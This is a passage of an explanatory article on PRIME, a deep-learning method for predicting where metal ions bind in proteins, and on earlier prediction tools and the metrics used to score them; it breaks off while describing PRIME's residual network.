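# PRIME: a deep-learning method for predicting where metals bind in proteins

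## Metal-binding sites, and what it means to predict one

PRIME (Probe-based Identification of Metal-binding sites) is a deep-learning method for predicting where metal ions bind in a protein. Shijie Xu and Akira Onoda developed it at Hokkaido University in Japan and described it in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and three-dimensional structure and returns the likely positions of up to 14 kinds of metal ion, including zinc, iron, copper, calcium, sodium and potassium.

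According to Hokkaido University's English press release, PRIME outperformed existing tools in tests across the 14 ions, including loosely bound ones that are traditionally hard to predict, and takes 11 seconds, about a tenth as long as current approaches. The Japanese release, Hokkaido University's *タンパク質の金属イオン結合部位を高精度・高速に予測する深層学習法を新規開発* (2026), adds that PRIME can predict which of several metals a site binds most selectively. Both releases also describe a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen protein families, in which PRIME gave about 14% of the proteins a high probability of binding a metal. More than half of those had no metal site recorded in existing databases.

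Xu and Onoda first described the method in October 2025 in a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), *Probe-Based Identification of Metal-Binding Sites Using Deep Learning Representations*. Its abstract already includes the claims about accuracy and speed, but gives no numbers. Hokkaido University's Japanese and English releases give different dates for the journal article. The Japanese release, published on 18 August 2026, says the article went online on 11 August. The English release appeared a day later on the research-news service AlphaGalileo as *A better way to find where metals bind in a protein*, and the university's own copy dates the article 12 June 2026. June may be when the journal accepted the paper, but that is a guess; the August date fits the timing of both announcements.

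This account draws on those two releases, the preprint's abstract, the public server's page (Onoda Lab's *PRIME*), and papers by other research groups. The material on PRIME itself is brief, so some details of its design and testing remain unclear.

### What metals do in proteins, and which atoms hold them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, folded into a particular shape. Many proteins, known as metalloproteins, work only with a metal ion in place. Some enzymes use zinc to break other molecules apart, haemoglobin carries oxygen on iron, and cells use calcium to pass signals. In other proteins the metal only holds the chain in shape, as zinc does in the small folds called zinc fingers. *Metal3D* (Dürr, Levy and Rothlisberger, 2023), a paper on a zinc predictor, reports that about a tenth of all enzyme-catalysed reactions depend on zinc, and that zinc appears in about 10%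 of the structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures.

Both releases repeat the usual estimate that a third of all proteins need a metal, but this figure is uncertain. The review *Metalloproteomics* treats it as a prediction and the true share as still largely unknown. Its example is *Pyrococcus furiosus*, a microbe whose genome encodes about 2,000 proteins, of which some 600 should be metalloproteins. When researchers separated the cell's contents and looked for metal, only half of the metal peaks they analysed contained a protein with a link to a known metalloprotein. Mechtinger et al. (2025), who built a zinc predictor called ZincSight, give a range of 25% to 50%. Counting entries in the PDB does not settle the question either, because crystallographers often add metal salts to help crystals form, and some of the ions in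 the archive are there only for that reason.

A metal ion is positively charged and binds where several atoms with electrons to share can surround it. In proteins, these donor atoms are nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur. Their arrangement around the ion is called its coordination, and their number is the coordination number. The metal-binding site is the place where the ion sits, together with the residues that hold it.

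Metals bind mostly to the side chains of four amino acids. The side chain is the part that differs from one amino acid to the next. Histidine supplies a nitrogen and cysteine a sulfur. Aspartate and glutamate each end in a carboxylate group, which has two oxygens, and either one or both can touch the metal. Every residue also has an oxygen in its backbone, the part that all amino acids share, and this oxygen can bind the metal too. Water molecules can fill the remaining positions around the metal.

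Zinc binds mostly to cysteine and histidine. *ZincBind*, a database of zinc sites, lists 109,363 zinc-holding residues (counting waters as residues), of which 40% are cysteines and 29% histidines. In the dataset behind the predictor *PinMyMetal*, 86% of zinc ions touch at least two cysteine or histidine residues.

Bazayeva, Andreini and Rosato (2024), in *A database overview of metal-coordination distances in metalloproteins*, measured 115,710 sites from the PDB and found that some metals have much more uniform surroundings than others. The figures below come from that survey, and the distances, in ångströms (Å, tenths of a nanometre), are for the highest-resolution structures.

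| Ion | Commonest coordination numbers | Main donor atoms in the protein | Typical distance to a donor atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc | 4 (61% of sites) | Sulfur of cysteine, nitrogen of histidine, oxygen of aspartate and glutamate | 1.97 Å to carboxylate oxygen, about 2.0 Å to nitrogen, 2.32 Å to sulfur |
| Calcium | 7 (34%), 6 (26%) | Oxygen, from backbone and side chains | 2.3 to 2.4 Å |
| Sodium | 5 (30%), 6 (24%) | Oxygen, from backbone and side chains | About 2.35 Å, with a second, smaller peak near 2.9 Å |
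| Potassium | 5 (26%), 4 and 6 (20% each) | Oxygen, mostly from the backbone | About 2.7 Å, or anywhere from 2.6 to 3 Å |

Zinc distances bunch tightly around these values. Bazayeva and colleagues attribute this to cysteine and histidine each having only one way to hold a metal, and to zinc always carrying the same charge in proteins. Sodium and potassium ions bind to oxygens mostly through the attraction between opposite charges, which allows many distances and arrangements. Some of the spread is probably error, because sodium is hard to model in crystal data. The second sodium peak may come partly from water molecules that crystallographers modelled incorrectly.

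A calcium ion in the enzyme 4-chlorobenzoyl coenzyme A dehalogenase illustrates the difficulty. *Investigation of Atomic Level Patterns in Protein—Small Ligand Interactions* lists the residues whose oxygens hold it: a glycine at position 49, then a leucine, two alanines, a threonine and a glutamine between positions 202 and 210. Glycine, leucine and alanine have no oxygen in their side chains, so at least four of the six contacts must come from the backbone. Every residue in the protein has the same backbone oxygen, so those three residue types don't indicate a metal-binding site. The fold creates the site by bringing the six residues together, which is a much less obvious signal than four cysteines close to one another in space.

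Water makes loose sites even harder to recognise from the protein alone. In the survey by Bazayeva and colleagues, 88% of transition-metal sites (zinc, iron, copper and nickel, but not manganese) had at most one water molecule touching the ion. Among sites for alkali and alkaline-earth metals, which include sodium, potassium, magnesium and calcium, 45% had at most one, and 16% had four or more. A site with four or more waters has few protein atoms around the ion for a program to recognise. Kozlovskii and Popov (2026), in *Multivalent ion binding site identification with structure-based deep learning*, saw this effect in their predictor, BiteNet<sub>I</sub>, which scored best on zinc, iron, manganese, cobalt and copper but still had difficulty with sodium and potassium.

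### How researchers measure a site

Most of what is known about these sites comes from X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers purify a protein, crystallize it, pass X-rays through the crystals and use the scattered rays to map where the electrons are. They then fit the atoms, including metal ions, into the map. Cryo-electron microscopy does not require crystals. Researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, image a very large number of copies and combine the images into one three-dimensional map.

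Structural data are accumulating quickly. wwPDB, the consortium that runs the PDB, counted 250,441 entries in March 2026, after more than 20,000 new depositions in 2025 (*2026 News*, 2026). The companion archive for electron microscopy released 10,000 maps in 2025, as many as it had held in 2019.

Even so, Kozlovskii and Popov call experimental mapping of ion sites "labor-intensive and expensive". Researchers must study each protein separately, and a structure does not always show which metal the protein contains. Identifying the metal may require a further experiment, such as measuring how the crystal absorbs X-rays of different energies. Without one, researchers sometimes record the wrong metal. According to *Recent Advances in Metalloproteomics*, purifying every protein in a cell and testing each for metal is impractical because of the number of proteins alone, and metals can also move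 from one protein to another and proteins can degrade during the process.

Measured positions also have errors, which matters when judging predictions against them. Bazayeva and colleagues estimate that errors in metal–donor distances range from a few hundredths of an ångström in the sharpest structures to around 1 Å in blurred ones.

### Which residues, where, and which metal

"Predicting a metal-binding site" can mean several things, and scores for one do not carry over to another.

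Some programs predict which residues bind a metal. *M-Ionic* (Shenoy, Kalakoti and colleagues, 2024) does this from the sequence alone, so it works on proteins whose structure is unknown. It lists the residues but does not give the metal's position. If a chain has two sites, their residues appear in the same list, and the user has to work out which belong together.

Other programs predict the coordinates of the ion itself. Dürr and colleagues distinguish these location predictors from predictors of binding residues, and class their own Metal3D as a location predictor. Predicting a location requires a three-dimensional structure as input, but the result gives more information, since anyone can recover the residues by listing those close to the predicted point. Kozlovskii and Popov did this when they compared Metal3D with residue-level tools.

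Dürr and colleagues trained Metal3D only on zinc and then ran it on proteins that hold other metals. It found most of the sites for every transition metal they tried, including iron, cobalt, nickel, copper and manganese. A zinc-trained model can therefore help find metal sites in general, but a hit from one is weak evidence that the site binds zinc in particular.

PRIME produces all of these in some form. According to Hokkaido University, one part of it gives each residue a probability of binding, and another evaluates candidate points in space and predicts the ion's exact position. Xu and Onoda trained and applied the method separately for each of the 14 ions, so determining which metal occupies a site requires comparing the separate results.

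### Scoring a prediction

A predicted ion almost never lands exactly on the measured one, so evaluators choose a distance cutoff and accept any prediction that falls within it. A prediction inside the cutoff is a true positive (TP), one with no real ion near enough is a false positive (FP), and a real site that no prediction reaches is a false negative (FN). Two measures follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

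recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of predicted sites that are real, and recall is the share of real sites that the program found. Either one is easy to inflate alone. A program that predicts a single site, the one it rates most probable, may well reach perfect precision, and a program that fills the protein with predictions will reach perfect recall. The F1 score therefore combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

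F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In an invented example, a protein has 10 real sites and a program makes 12 predictions. Eight of the predictions lie within 2 Å of a real ion, each near a different one. That gives 8 true positives, 4 false positives and 2 false negatives. Precision is 8/12 (0.67), recall is 8/10 (0.80) and F1 is 16/22 (0.73).

The same predictions can be scored with a different cutoff. Suppose 3 of the 8 hits lie more than 1 Å from their ions, and one of the 4 stray predictions lies 4 Å from an ion that the program missed.

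| Cutoff | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 5 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 Å | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 5 Å | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The program is the same in every row. A cutoff of 1 Å is arguably too strict for blurred structures, where the measurement can be off by about that much. At 5 Å, more than twice the length of a zinc–sulfur bond, a prediction counted as correct may be on the far side of the residues that hold the metal. Dürr and colleagues used 5 Å, but they also reported that the accepted predictions were 0.70 Å from the real ions on average at Metal3D's strictest setting. This shows that the predictions at that setting were generally well placed despite the generous cutoff.

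Precision also depends on how false positives are counted. Dürr and colleagues counted each cluster of nearby false positives as one. If the 4 stray predictions in the invented case formed a single cluster, they would count as one false positive and precision would rise from 0.67 to 0.89. Most programs also attach a probability to each site, so the user can set a stricter threshold to reduce false predictions, though this discards real sites too. Metal3D made 9 false predictions at a threshold of 0.75 and 1 at 0.9.

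For programs that name residues, the commonest summary is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which nearly every method in the tables of *A Comprehensive Review of Computation-Based Metal-Binding Prediction Approaches at the Residue Level* reports. It is the correlation between prediction and truth: 1 for a perfect match, 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth, −1 for complete disagreement. Its formula brings in the true negatives (TN), the cases that the program rightly left alone:

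MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Predictions for individual residues need a measure like this because so few residues bind metal. In a chain of 300 residues with 4 binders, a program that never predicts binding labels 98.7% of the residues correctly but is useless. MCC also quantifies the contrast between regular and loose sites. On one standard benchmark, Kozlovskii and Popov report values of 0.84 for zinc, 0.64 for calcium and 0.42 for magnesium.

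The MCC formula is hard to apply to ion positions because nobody can say how many points of empty space a program correctly left empty. In the invented case at 2 Å, the MCC is 0.51 if we count 10 such points and 0.70 if we count 100. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved that as this count grows without limit, the MCC approaches the square root of precision times recall. Here that limit is √(0.67 × 0.80), or 0.73, about the same as F1. An MCC for positions therefore adds little to precision and recall. An MCC for residues is a different quantity, so the two should not be compared.

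In the Japanese release, Hokkaido University plots PRIME's precision and recall for each ion but gives no distance cutoff for them. Onoda Lab lists a server setting of 3.0 Å, but the server uses it to merge predicted ions less than this distance apart into one site.

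## How metal sites were predicted before PRIME

Programs that search protein structures for metal sites date from the 1990s. The earliest used the fact that atoms next to a metal are usually less hydrophobic (water-repelling) than those further out (Andreini and Rosato, 2022, *Structural Bioinformatics and Deep Learning of Metalloproteins*). They compared the inner and outer atoms of a sphere and looked for places where this contrast was strongest. A later program, CHED, searched for three residues whose donor atoms were about as far apart as in known metal sites. It considered only cysteine (C), histidine (H), glutamate (E) and aspartate (D), which gave it its name. Several later methods had the same restriction.

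### Matching known sites

MIB2, a web server, looks for parts of a protein that resemble metal sites already in the PDB. Its method goes back to a 2012 paper by Lu, Lin and colleagues, *Prediction of Metal Ion–Binding Sites in Proteins Using the Fragment Transformation Method*. They built a library of templates from known structures by cutting out all residues with an atom within 3.5 Å of a metal ion. They kept only sites with more than two such residues, which left 1,410 templates for six metals.

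The residues of a site are often far apart in the sequence, so lining up two stretches of sequence will not reveal a match. The program instead treats three backbone atoms of each residue as a small triangle. It pairs every residue of the protein with every residue of a template and calculates the rotation and shift that would lay one triangle on the other. If the protein contains a copy of the template's site, several pairs will need nearly the same movement, and the program groups them together. It scores the group on how closely the matched atoms coincide and how similar the amino acids are, and predicts that residues scoring above a threshold bind metal. The template includes its metal, so a match also gives a position for the ion. Lu and colleagues used a copper site from human ceruloplasmin, a blood protein, to find the copper site in plastocyanin, a bacterial protein.

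The current server, National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University's *MIB2*, covers 18 metal ions. It accepts a PDB entry, a protein sequence alone, or a structure predicted by Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold.

A template method can't find a site unlike any in its library, and a bigger library does not necessarily solve this. Dürr and colleagues found that MIB2 had only slightly higher recall than its predecessor, although the number of zinc templates had grown from 499 to 2,446. They also describe a failure of AlphaFill, which copies metals into AlphaFold models from related PDB structures if the two sequences are at least 25% identical. It placed the zinc ions in the human enzyme ZDHHC15, which is 64% identical to a known structure, but not in ZDHHC23, which has the same site but is only 24% identical.

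Loose sites are also harder to match because they are less regular. At a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of non-binding residues, Lu and colleagues recovered 86% of copper-binding residues with 74 templates, but only 49% of calcium-binding residues with 407 and 37% of magnesium-binding residues with 209. The extra templates evidently did not make up for the less regular sites. Lu and colleagues suggest that the backbone oxygens in many calcium and magnesium sites partly explain the lower recovery. Copper's higher recovery may also be partly due to copper proteins belonging to fewer families, which would make a good template easier to find.

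### Searching the space around the backbone

BioMetAll does not use templates. Its developers assumed that the backbone's shape determines where a metal could bind, even when the side chains point the wrong way. If so, the program would be useful for apo structures (determined without the metal) and for rough models, where side chains are often out of place.

BioMetAll, as Andreini and Rosato describe it, keeps only three backbone atoms and the first side-chain carbon of each residue. It fills the space in and around the protein with a regular grid of virtual metal ions, or probes, and removes any within 1 Å of an atom. For each remaining probe, it checks which nearby residues have the right geometry to hold a metal there, using ranges taken from a database of known sites. Probes with enough fitting residues of suitable types pass. These tend to cluster, and the program treats the largest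 cluster as the most likely site. In the developers' tests, the largest cluster overlapped the real site in 75% of cases.

BioMetAll's weakness is that it passes or fails each probe without giving a probability, so the only guide to a prediction's quality is the number of probes in its cluster. When Dürr and colleagues took the centre of each cluster as the predicted position, it was on average 2.7 Å from the real zinc, even among the sites that BioMetAll had found. Ignoring the side chains is another weakness, because many backbones could hold a metal if they carried different residues or if the side chains reached far enough. In *Benchmarking Zinc-Binding Site Predictors*, Ciofalo, Laveglia and colleagues (2025) tested the program on apo structures, for which it should be well suited, and its five best predictions per structure found fewer than a fifth of the sites.

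PRIME also checks probes in the space around a protein, but it uses a neural network to judge them.

### Protein language models

Many proteins have a known sequence but no measured structure. The most successful programs for predicting metal sites in these proteins use a protein language model, a neural network trained on a very large number of natural sequences. This training needs no information about metals.

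In the usual form of training, software hides some residues in a sequence, and the network assigns a probability to each of the 20 amino acids at every hidden position. The software then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that control its calculations) to make the real residues more probable. It repeats this over millions of sequences.

Zinc fingers are an example of how this helps find metals. Andreini and Rosato describe a common zinc finger pattern as two cysteines separated by two residues, then 12 other residues, then two histidines separated by two residues. If the software hides one cysteine, the other cysteine and the two histidines strongly suggest what is missing. A network can predict the hidden cysteine well only if its weights capture this pattern, so it learns to represent zinc fingers without labels for zinc binding.

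In *Prediction of Protein Ion–Ligand Binding Sites with ELECTRA*, Essien, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead trained such a model to detect residues that had been swapped for others, then trained it further to predict binding sites for nine metals.

Researchers mostly use the trained language model for its embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model computes for each residue, based on both the residue and the rest of the sequence. The version of Meta's ESM-2 language model that M-Ionic uses produces 1,280 numbers per residue. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but a cysteine in a zinc finger gets a different list from a cysteine elsewhere. A second, much smaller network can learn from known sites which embeddings belong to metal-binding residues. *Deep learning for the PSIPRED Protein Analysis Workbench* describes DMPmetal, a simple version of this approach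 that applies a small classifier to embeddings from a language model with 1.2 billion weights.

LMetalSite, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, adds a transformer on top of the embeddings. A transformer is a network that updates the numbers for each residue using those of all the others, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. LMetalSite predicts which residues bind zinc, calcium, magnesium and manganese. It uses the same network for all four metals except in the final step, which is separate for each metal. This is called multi-task learning, and it means that data on zinc can improve predictions for manganese, which has far fewer known sites.

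M-Ionic, the sequence-only program by Shenoy and colleagues, predicts binding sites for eight metal ions plus phosphate and sulfate. It compresses each residue's embedding from 1,280 numbers to 128, passes the result through four transformer layers and returns a probability for each ion at each residue. To test how much residue order mattered, its developers shuffled the residues during training while leaving each embedding unchanged. Performance stayed the same, so the network was working from one residue at a time, and any information it used about neighbouring residues was already in the embedding.

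Shenoy and colleagues also tried adding structural information, and the predictions got worse. The 14 numbers they added described the local shape of the backbone at each residue and how exposed the residue was to water, but not which other residues were nearby in space. A metal site depends on which residues are near each other, so the result doesn't show that structure is useless for prediction.

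In another test, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the metal-binding residues with other amino acids to see whether the predicted sites would disappear. M-Ionic correctly changed its prediction for 72% of zinc-binding residues and 63% of calcium-binding ones, but for fewer than half of those that bind each of the other ions. For those ions it often still predicted a site, presumably because the rest of the sequence looked like that of a metal-binding protein.

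### Residues that evolve together

MetalNet gets some spatial information from sequences alone. If two residues bind the same metal ion, a mutation in one may ruin the site unless the other changes too, so over evolution such residues tend to change together or not at all. MetalNet aligns the sequences of related proteins from many species and uses a language model trained on such alignments to estimate which pairs of positions are linked in this way.

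*Co-Evolution-Based Metal-Binding Residue Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Rastegari, Tabakhi and colleagues, 2025) explains how MetalNet uses the linked pairs to predict metal sites. The program keeps only pairs made up of cysteine, histidine, glutamate or aspartate, and a classifier predicts which of them bind a metal. MetalNet then joins these pairs into networks and compares the networks with known patterns to identify the metal. This last step fails if a network has an unfamiliar shape or consists of a single pair. *MetalNet2* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents an improved version that adds embeddings and uses a trained classifier to identify the metal. This version still considers each pair separately, so it does not use the fact that three or four residues are all linked to one another. Rastegari and colleagues built a program, MBGNN, to analyse the whole network at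 once.

All of these programs depend on finding linked pairs. In the test proteins that Rastegari and colleagues used, 1,826 of the 1,981 metal-binding residues of the four types had a strong enough link to another one, so the programs could not find the remaining 8%. They also cannot find sites made of other residues, such as the calcium site in 4-chlorobenzoyl coenzyme A dehalogenase.

### Voxel grids and three-dimensional convolution

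Metal3D applies a method from image recognition to the full three-dimensional structure of a protein. A digital photograph is a flat grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Metal3D divides a box around a residue, 16 Å on each side, into cubes 0.5 Å wide, called voxels. Each voxel has eight numbers, called channels. One channel records whether any atom is there, and the others record whether the atoms are aromatic, hydrophobic, positively charged, negatively charged, able to give a hydrogen bond, able to accept one, or of a kind that binds metals. The box contains 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, or about 262,000 numbers in all.

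The network processes this grid by convolution. It takes a small block of weights called a filter, three voxels (1.5 Å) wide, and places it over one part of the grid. It multiplies each number by the weight in the same position, adds the products and writes the total into a new grid. Then it moves the filter by one voxel and repeats the calculation. In the first layer, the value at the point (x, y, z) is

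out(x, y, z) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, i, j, k) × in(c, x + i, y + j, z + k))

where *in* is the input grid, *w* the filter's weights and *b* a constant. The sum runs over the eight channels *c* and over the values −1, 0 and 1 for each of *i*, *j* and *k*, so one filter has 8 × 27 = 216 weights. A filter might come to give high values where, for example, a negatively charged atom lies beside an empty space. Later layers apply new filters to the results of earlier ones and so respond to larger arrangements. One layer has a filter 8 Å wide, enough to cover residues on opposite sides of a metal. The last layer gives every voxel a probability of containing zinc.

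Because the same filters pass over the whole grid, they can detect an arrangement of atoms anywhere in the box, but they do not automatically detect it when it is rotated. Dürr and colleagues therefore rotated the boxes at random during training. They used 252,324 boxes from 2,085 structures, half centred on residues near a zinc ion and half on other residues.

To search a whole protein, Metal3D examines a box around every cysteine, histidine, aspartate and glutamate and averages the overlapping results into a single map. It then groups neighbouring voxels with a probability above 0.15 and places one ion in each group. This grouping can merge two ions that are close together. For example, NDM-1, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, has two zinc ions 4 Å apart. Both appear in the map, but Metal3D places only one with its default settings.

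Metal3D's other main limitation comes from its training data. Dürr and colleagues give the example of a typical sodium site, in which two backbone oxygens and an asparagine side chain hold the ion. Metal3D assigned this site a probability of about 5%, no higher than the background noise. It found sodium only where at least two side chains touched the ion, as they usually do with zinc.

AllMetal3D uses the same type of network, trained on more metals and on water. According to Kozlovskii and Popov, it can sort a predicted site into six classes: alkali metals, magnesium, calcium, zinc, other transition metals, and no metal. It does not distinguish sodium from potassium, or iron from copper.

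### One network for many ions

BiteNet<sub>I</sub>, by Kozlovskii and Popov, came out in July 2026, about nine months after the PRIME preprint, but it shows how much the voxel approach had improved.

| | Metal3D | BiteNet<sub>I</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the grid | 16 Å, centred on one residue | 64 Å |
| Width of a voxel | 0.5 Å | 1 Å |
| Channels | 8, mostly chemical properties | 11 atom types |
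| Result | Probability of zinc in each voxel | Probability and coordinates for each kind of ion, in cells 4 Å wide |
| Ions in training | Zinc | 14, of which 11 are metals |

The 11 channels of BiteNet<sub>I</sub> represent sulfur, four types of nitrogen, three of oxygen and three of carbon, so the sulfur of cysteine, the ring nitrogens of histidine and the oxygens of the backbone appear in different channels. The program spreads each atom over several voxels, with a value that falls with distance *r* from the atom's centre as exp(−2*r*²/*r*ₐ²), where *r*ₐ is the atom's radius. One radius from the centre, the value is 14% of its peak. The program runs the protein through the network in 50 orientations and averages the results.

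Kozlovskii and Popov also had to deal with inconsistent data. The same site may hold zinc in one PDB structure, another metal in a second and nothing in a third, so a network trained on all three gets contradictory labels. They copied ions between nearly identical sites, which made the labels more consistent and raised the number of examples from 35,612 to 75,647, but added no new kinds of site. The extra examples did not improve accuracy, and the version trained without them scored slightly higher on the original structures.

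Kozlovskii and Popov also compared one network for all the ions with a separate network for each, the design Xu and Onoda chose for PRIME. Accuracy was almost the same, but the single network was about ten times faster. Elsewhere, they take BiteNet<sub>I</sub>'s advantage over Metal3D on zinc as a sign that training on many ions may help. Their comparison of single and separate networks gives little support for this, and BiteNet<sub>I</sub> and Metal3D differ in many other ways.

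At many of the sites BiteNet<sub>I</sub> misses, the protein barely touches the metal. Examples include a magnesium ion surrounded by six water molecules and a zinc ion held by one histidine and three waters. Some of its false positives are understandable, such as an iron predicted at the centre of a haem group, where there is an iron atom that is part of a larger molecule. When Kozlovskii and Popov included water molecules in the grid, its accuracy score rose from 0.58 to 0.70. But many experimental structures lack the relevant waters, and AlphaFold models contain none, so the standard version of the program leaves them out.

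### Hybrid and generative methods

*PinMyMetal* presents a hybrid machine-learning system for predicting where transition metals bind. The system searches for sites where donor atoms form a tetrahedron or an octahedron around the metal, and gives each site a certainty score based on the local structure and chemistry. It does not need a related protein with a known metal site.

*SuperMetal* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Its network learns to reverse random movements of ions away from their real positions. To make a prediction, the program starts with ions in random positions and moves them in small steps towards likely sites. It needs neither a template nor a fixed grid of candidate points.

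AlphaFold 3 also uses diffusion, but it predicts the protein and its ions together. The user enters the amino-acid sequence and lists everything else in the complex, for example two zinc ions. The program generates positions for all the atoms and gives each a confidence score. It doesn't determine whether the protein binds zinc, so if the user asks for two zinc ions, the result will contain two, and only a low confidence score will suggest that they don't belong there.

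AlphaFold 3 users must specify which metal to place in a protein and how many ions. This made the program awkward to use when Ciofalo and colleagues applied it to 67 yeast proteins whose metal content was unknown. They first asked for one zinc ion in each protein. If the results, together with those of three other programs, pointed to more than one site, they ran AlphaFold 3 again with the higher number. They had to choose this number carefully because it can change the predicted shape of the protein itself. They also knew they were looking for zinc, but someone who didn't know which metal a protein binds would have to repeat the process for each candidate.

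### What was still missing

Sequence-based programs were fast and needed no structure, but they could not predict the ion's position. They also seem to lose accuracy when the protein's fold matters more than its residue types. In Kozlovskii and Popov's comparison, LMetalSite matched BiteNet<sub>I</sub> on zinc but was well behind on calcium, which backbone oxygens often bind. *S1-Omni* (2026) similarly reports that, on all nine metals tested, a general scientific model working mainly from sequence did worse than a specialist program that uses structural features. This is weaker evidence, because the specialist program might have done better even without those features.

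The main argument for ignoring structure had meanwhile become much weaker, because AlphaFold models were available for a great many proteins and newer programs could predict a structure from a single sequence. *Genome-scale annotation of protein binding sites* notes that one of these programs, ESMFold, replaced the slow search for related sequences with a language model, which made it about ten times faster with nearly the same accuracy.

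Programs that used a protein's structure could give the metal's position, but they were much slower than sequence-based ones, taking from several seconds to most of a minute per protein in Kozlovskii and Popov's tests. Most also did best on zinc and similar metals. Some ions were harder to predict because there were too few examples. Shenoy and colleagues, for instance, left out every ion found in fewer than 1,000 proteins. Sodium and potassium were also difficult because their sites are irregular, and many programs did not cover them. Both are missing from MIB2's 18 ions, from M-Ionic and from MetalNet2's training data.

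An earlier program, PT-LM-GNN, combined sequence and structure by attaching language-model embeddings to a map of which residues are in contact, but it predicts only the binding residues, and for only five metals. Xu and Onoda set out to combine a language model with a prediction of the ion's exact position, for loosely bound ions as well as for zinc.

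## How PRIME works, step by step

PRIME predicts metal sites in four steps, which Hokkaido University outlines in its Japanese release. First, a network called PRIME-seq takes the amino-acid sequence and gives each residue a probability of binding a particular metal. An algorithm then places candidate points, called probes, around the residues with high probabilities. A second network, PRIME-probe, examines the part of the protein around each probe and predicts whether the metal binds there and, if so, its exact position. Finally, PRIME discards weak candidates and merges those that lie close together. Each ion has its own version of PRIME, so searching for both zinc and calcium requires running all four steps twice.

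Hokkaido University does not name the language model, give the rule for placing probes, or say how many layers PRIME-probe has or how large a region it examines. Published descriptions of several related programs do include such details and show how each step can be done.

The example throughout this section is an invented protein of 120 residues that holds one zinc ion between four atoms: the sulfurs of two cysteines, at positions 31 and 34, and a nitrogen from each of two histidines, at positions 52 and 56. The sulfurs are 2.3 Å from the zinc and the nitrogens 2.0 Å, and the four atoms lie towards the corners of a regular tetrahedron. All the probabilities and cutoffs in the example are also made up.

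### Scoring the residues

PRIME-seq uses a protein language model to turn each residue into an embedding, then uses the embeddings to calculate the probability that each residue binds the metal. Onoda explains in Hokkaido University's English release that today's sequences still carry traces of metal-binding sites because evolution has preserved many of them.

M-Ionic and LMetalSite work in much the same way, but for them the list of binding residues is the final result. PRIME uses it only to decide where to look, which changes the cost of a mistake. If PRIME-seq gives a high probability to a residue that binds nothing, PRIME places some unnecessary probes, and PRIME-probe can still reject them. If PRIME-seq gives low probabilities to every residue of a real site, no probe goes there and the later steps cannot find it. The overall recall is therefore a product:

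recall = (share of real sites that get a probe) × (share of those sites that PRIME-probe accepts)

If 95% of sites get a probe and PRIME-probe accepts 90% of those, the recall is 85.5%. Even a perfect second network could not raise recall above 95%, so it makes sense to set a low cutoff in the first step and leave the strict selection to the second.

However, PRIME-seq does not have to identify every residue of a site. Suppose that in the invented protein it gives scores of 0.97 and 0.96 to the cysteines and 0.91 to histidine 52, but only 0.38 to histidine 56. It also gives 0.62 to histidine 90, which lies on the protein's surface and binds nothing. With a cutoff of 0.5, PRIME-seq misses histidine 56, one of the four binding residues, and wrongly includes histidine 90.

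### Placing the probes

A grid covering a protein and the space around it has a great many points. A box 40 Å on each side contains 64,000 points spaced 1 Å apart, or 512,000 spaced 0.5 Å apart. BioMetAll can check a whole grid because it applies only a quick geometric test to each point. Running a deep neural network at every point would take far longer.

PRIME chooses its residues by predicted probability, so in principle it can place probes around a glycine or a leucine, if PRIME-seq has learned to recognise the sites that contain them. Metal3D saves time by examining only the surroundings of cysteine, histidine, aspartate and glutamate. Dürr and colleagues found at least one of these four residues near 98% of the zinc sites in their training data. The same restriction would be much less suitable for potassium, which often binds to backbone oxygens.

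According to Hokkaido University, the algorithm takes the geometric arrangement of the high-scoring residues into account. Metal1D, a simpler program that Dürr and colleagues developed alongside Metal3D, shows one way to calculate a point from such residues. It groups high-scoring residues that are near one another and places the metal at a weighted average of their positions:

**r**(site) = Σ *s*ᵢ**r**ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ

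Here **r**ᵢ is the position of the atom in residue *i* that is most likely to bind the metal, and *s*ᵢ is the residue's score. The result is approximate. Where Metal1D found a real zinc site, its prediction was on average 2.06 Å from the ion, compared with about 0.7 Å for Metal3D. Dürr and colleagues suggested using Metal1D as a fast first filter for large databases and running Metal3D afterwards. PRIME splits the work in a similar way within each protein.

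For the invented protein, assume an even simpler rule that places one probe at the plain average position of every group of two or three neighbouring donor atoms. The two cysteines and histidine 52 then produce four probes. The one based on all three atoms is 0.74 Å from the zinc, and the three based on pairs are 1.25 to 1.33 Å away. If histidine 56 had also passed the cutoff, the average of all four atoms would have been 0.09 Å from the zinc. Histidine 90 has no high-scoring neighbour, so it gets a single probe 2 Å from its nitrogen. This gives PRIME-probe five points to examine instead of tens of thousands.

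PRIME's public server can shorten the list further. Onoda Lab describes a setting that ranks the probes by "coordination statistics", and users can enter 0 to keep all of them. The lab does not define these statistics, but they presumably measure how closely a probe's surroundings resemble those of known metal ions. Metal1D, for example, uses a simple count of how often each combination of residues holds zinc in the PDB. Its developers found 208 combinations that each occurred in more than five different proteins. By such a count, a probe between two cysteines and a histidine would rank well above one beside a lone histidine. Keeping only the highest-ranked probes may therefore discard a real site with an unusual combination of residues.

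### The residual network

PRIME-probe is a ResNet3D, or three-dimensional residual network ("residual" here is unrelated to amino-acid residues). Like Metal3D, these networks normally take a voxel grid as input and process it by convolution, but they can have many more layers.

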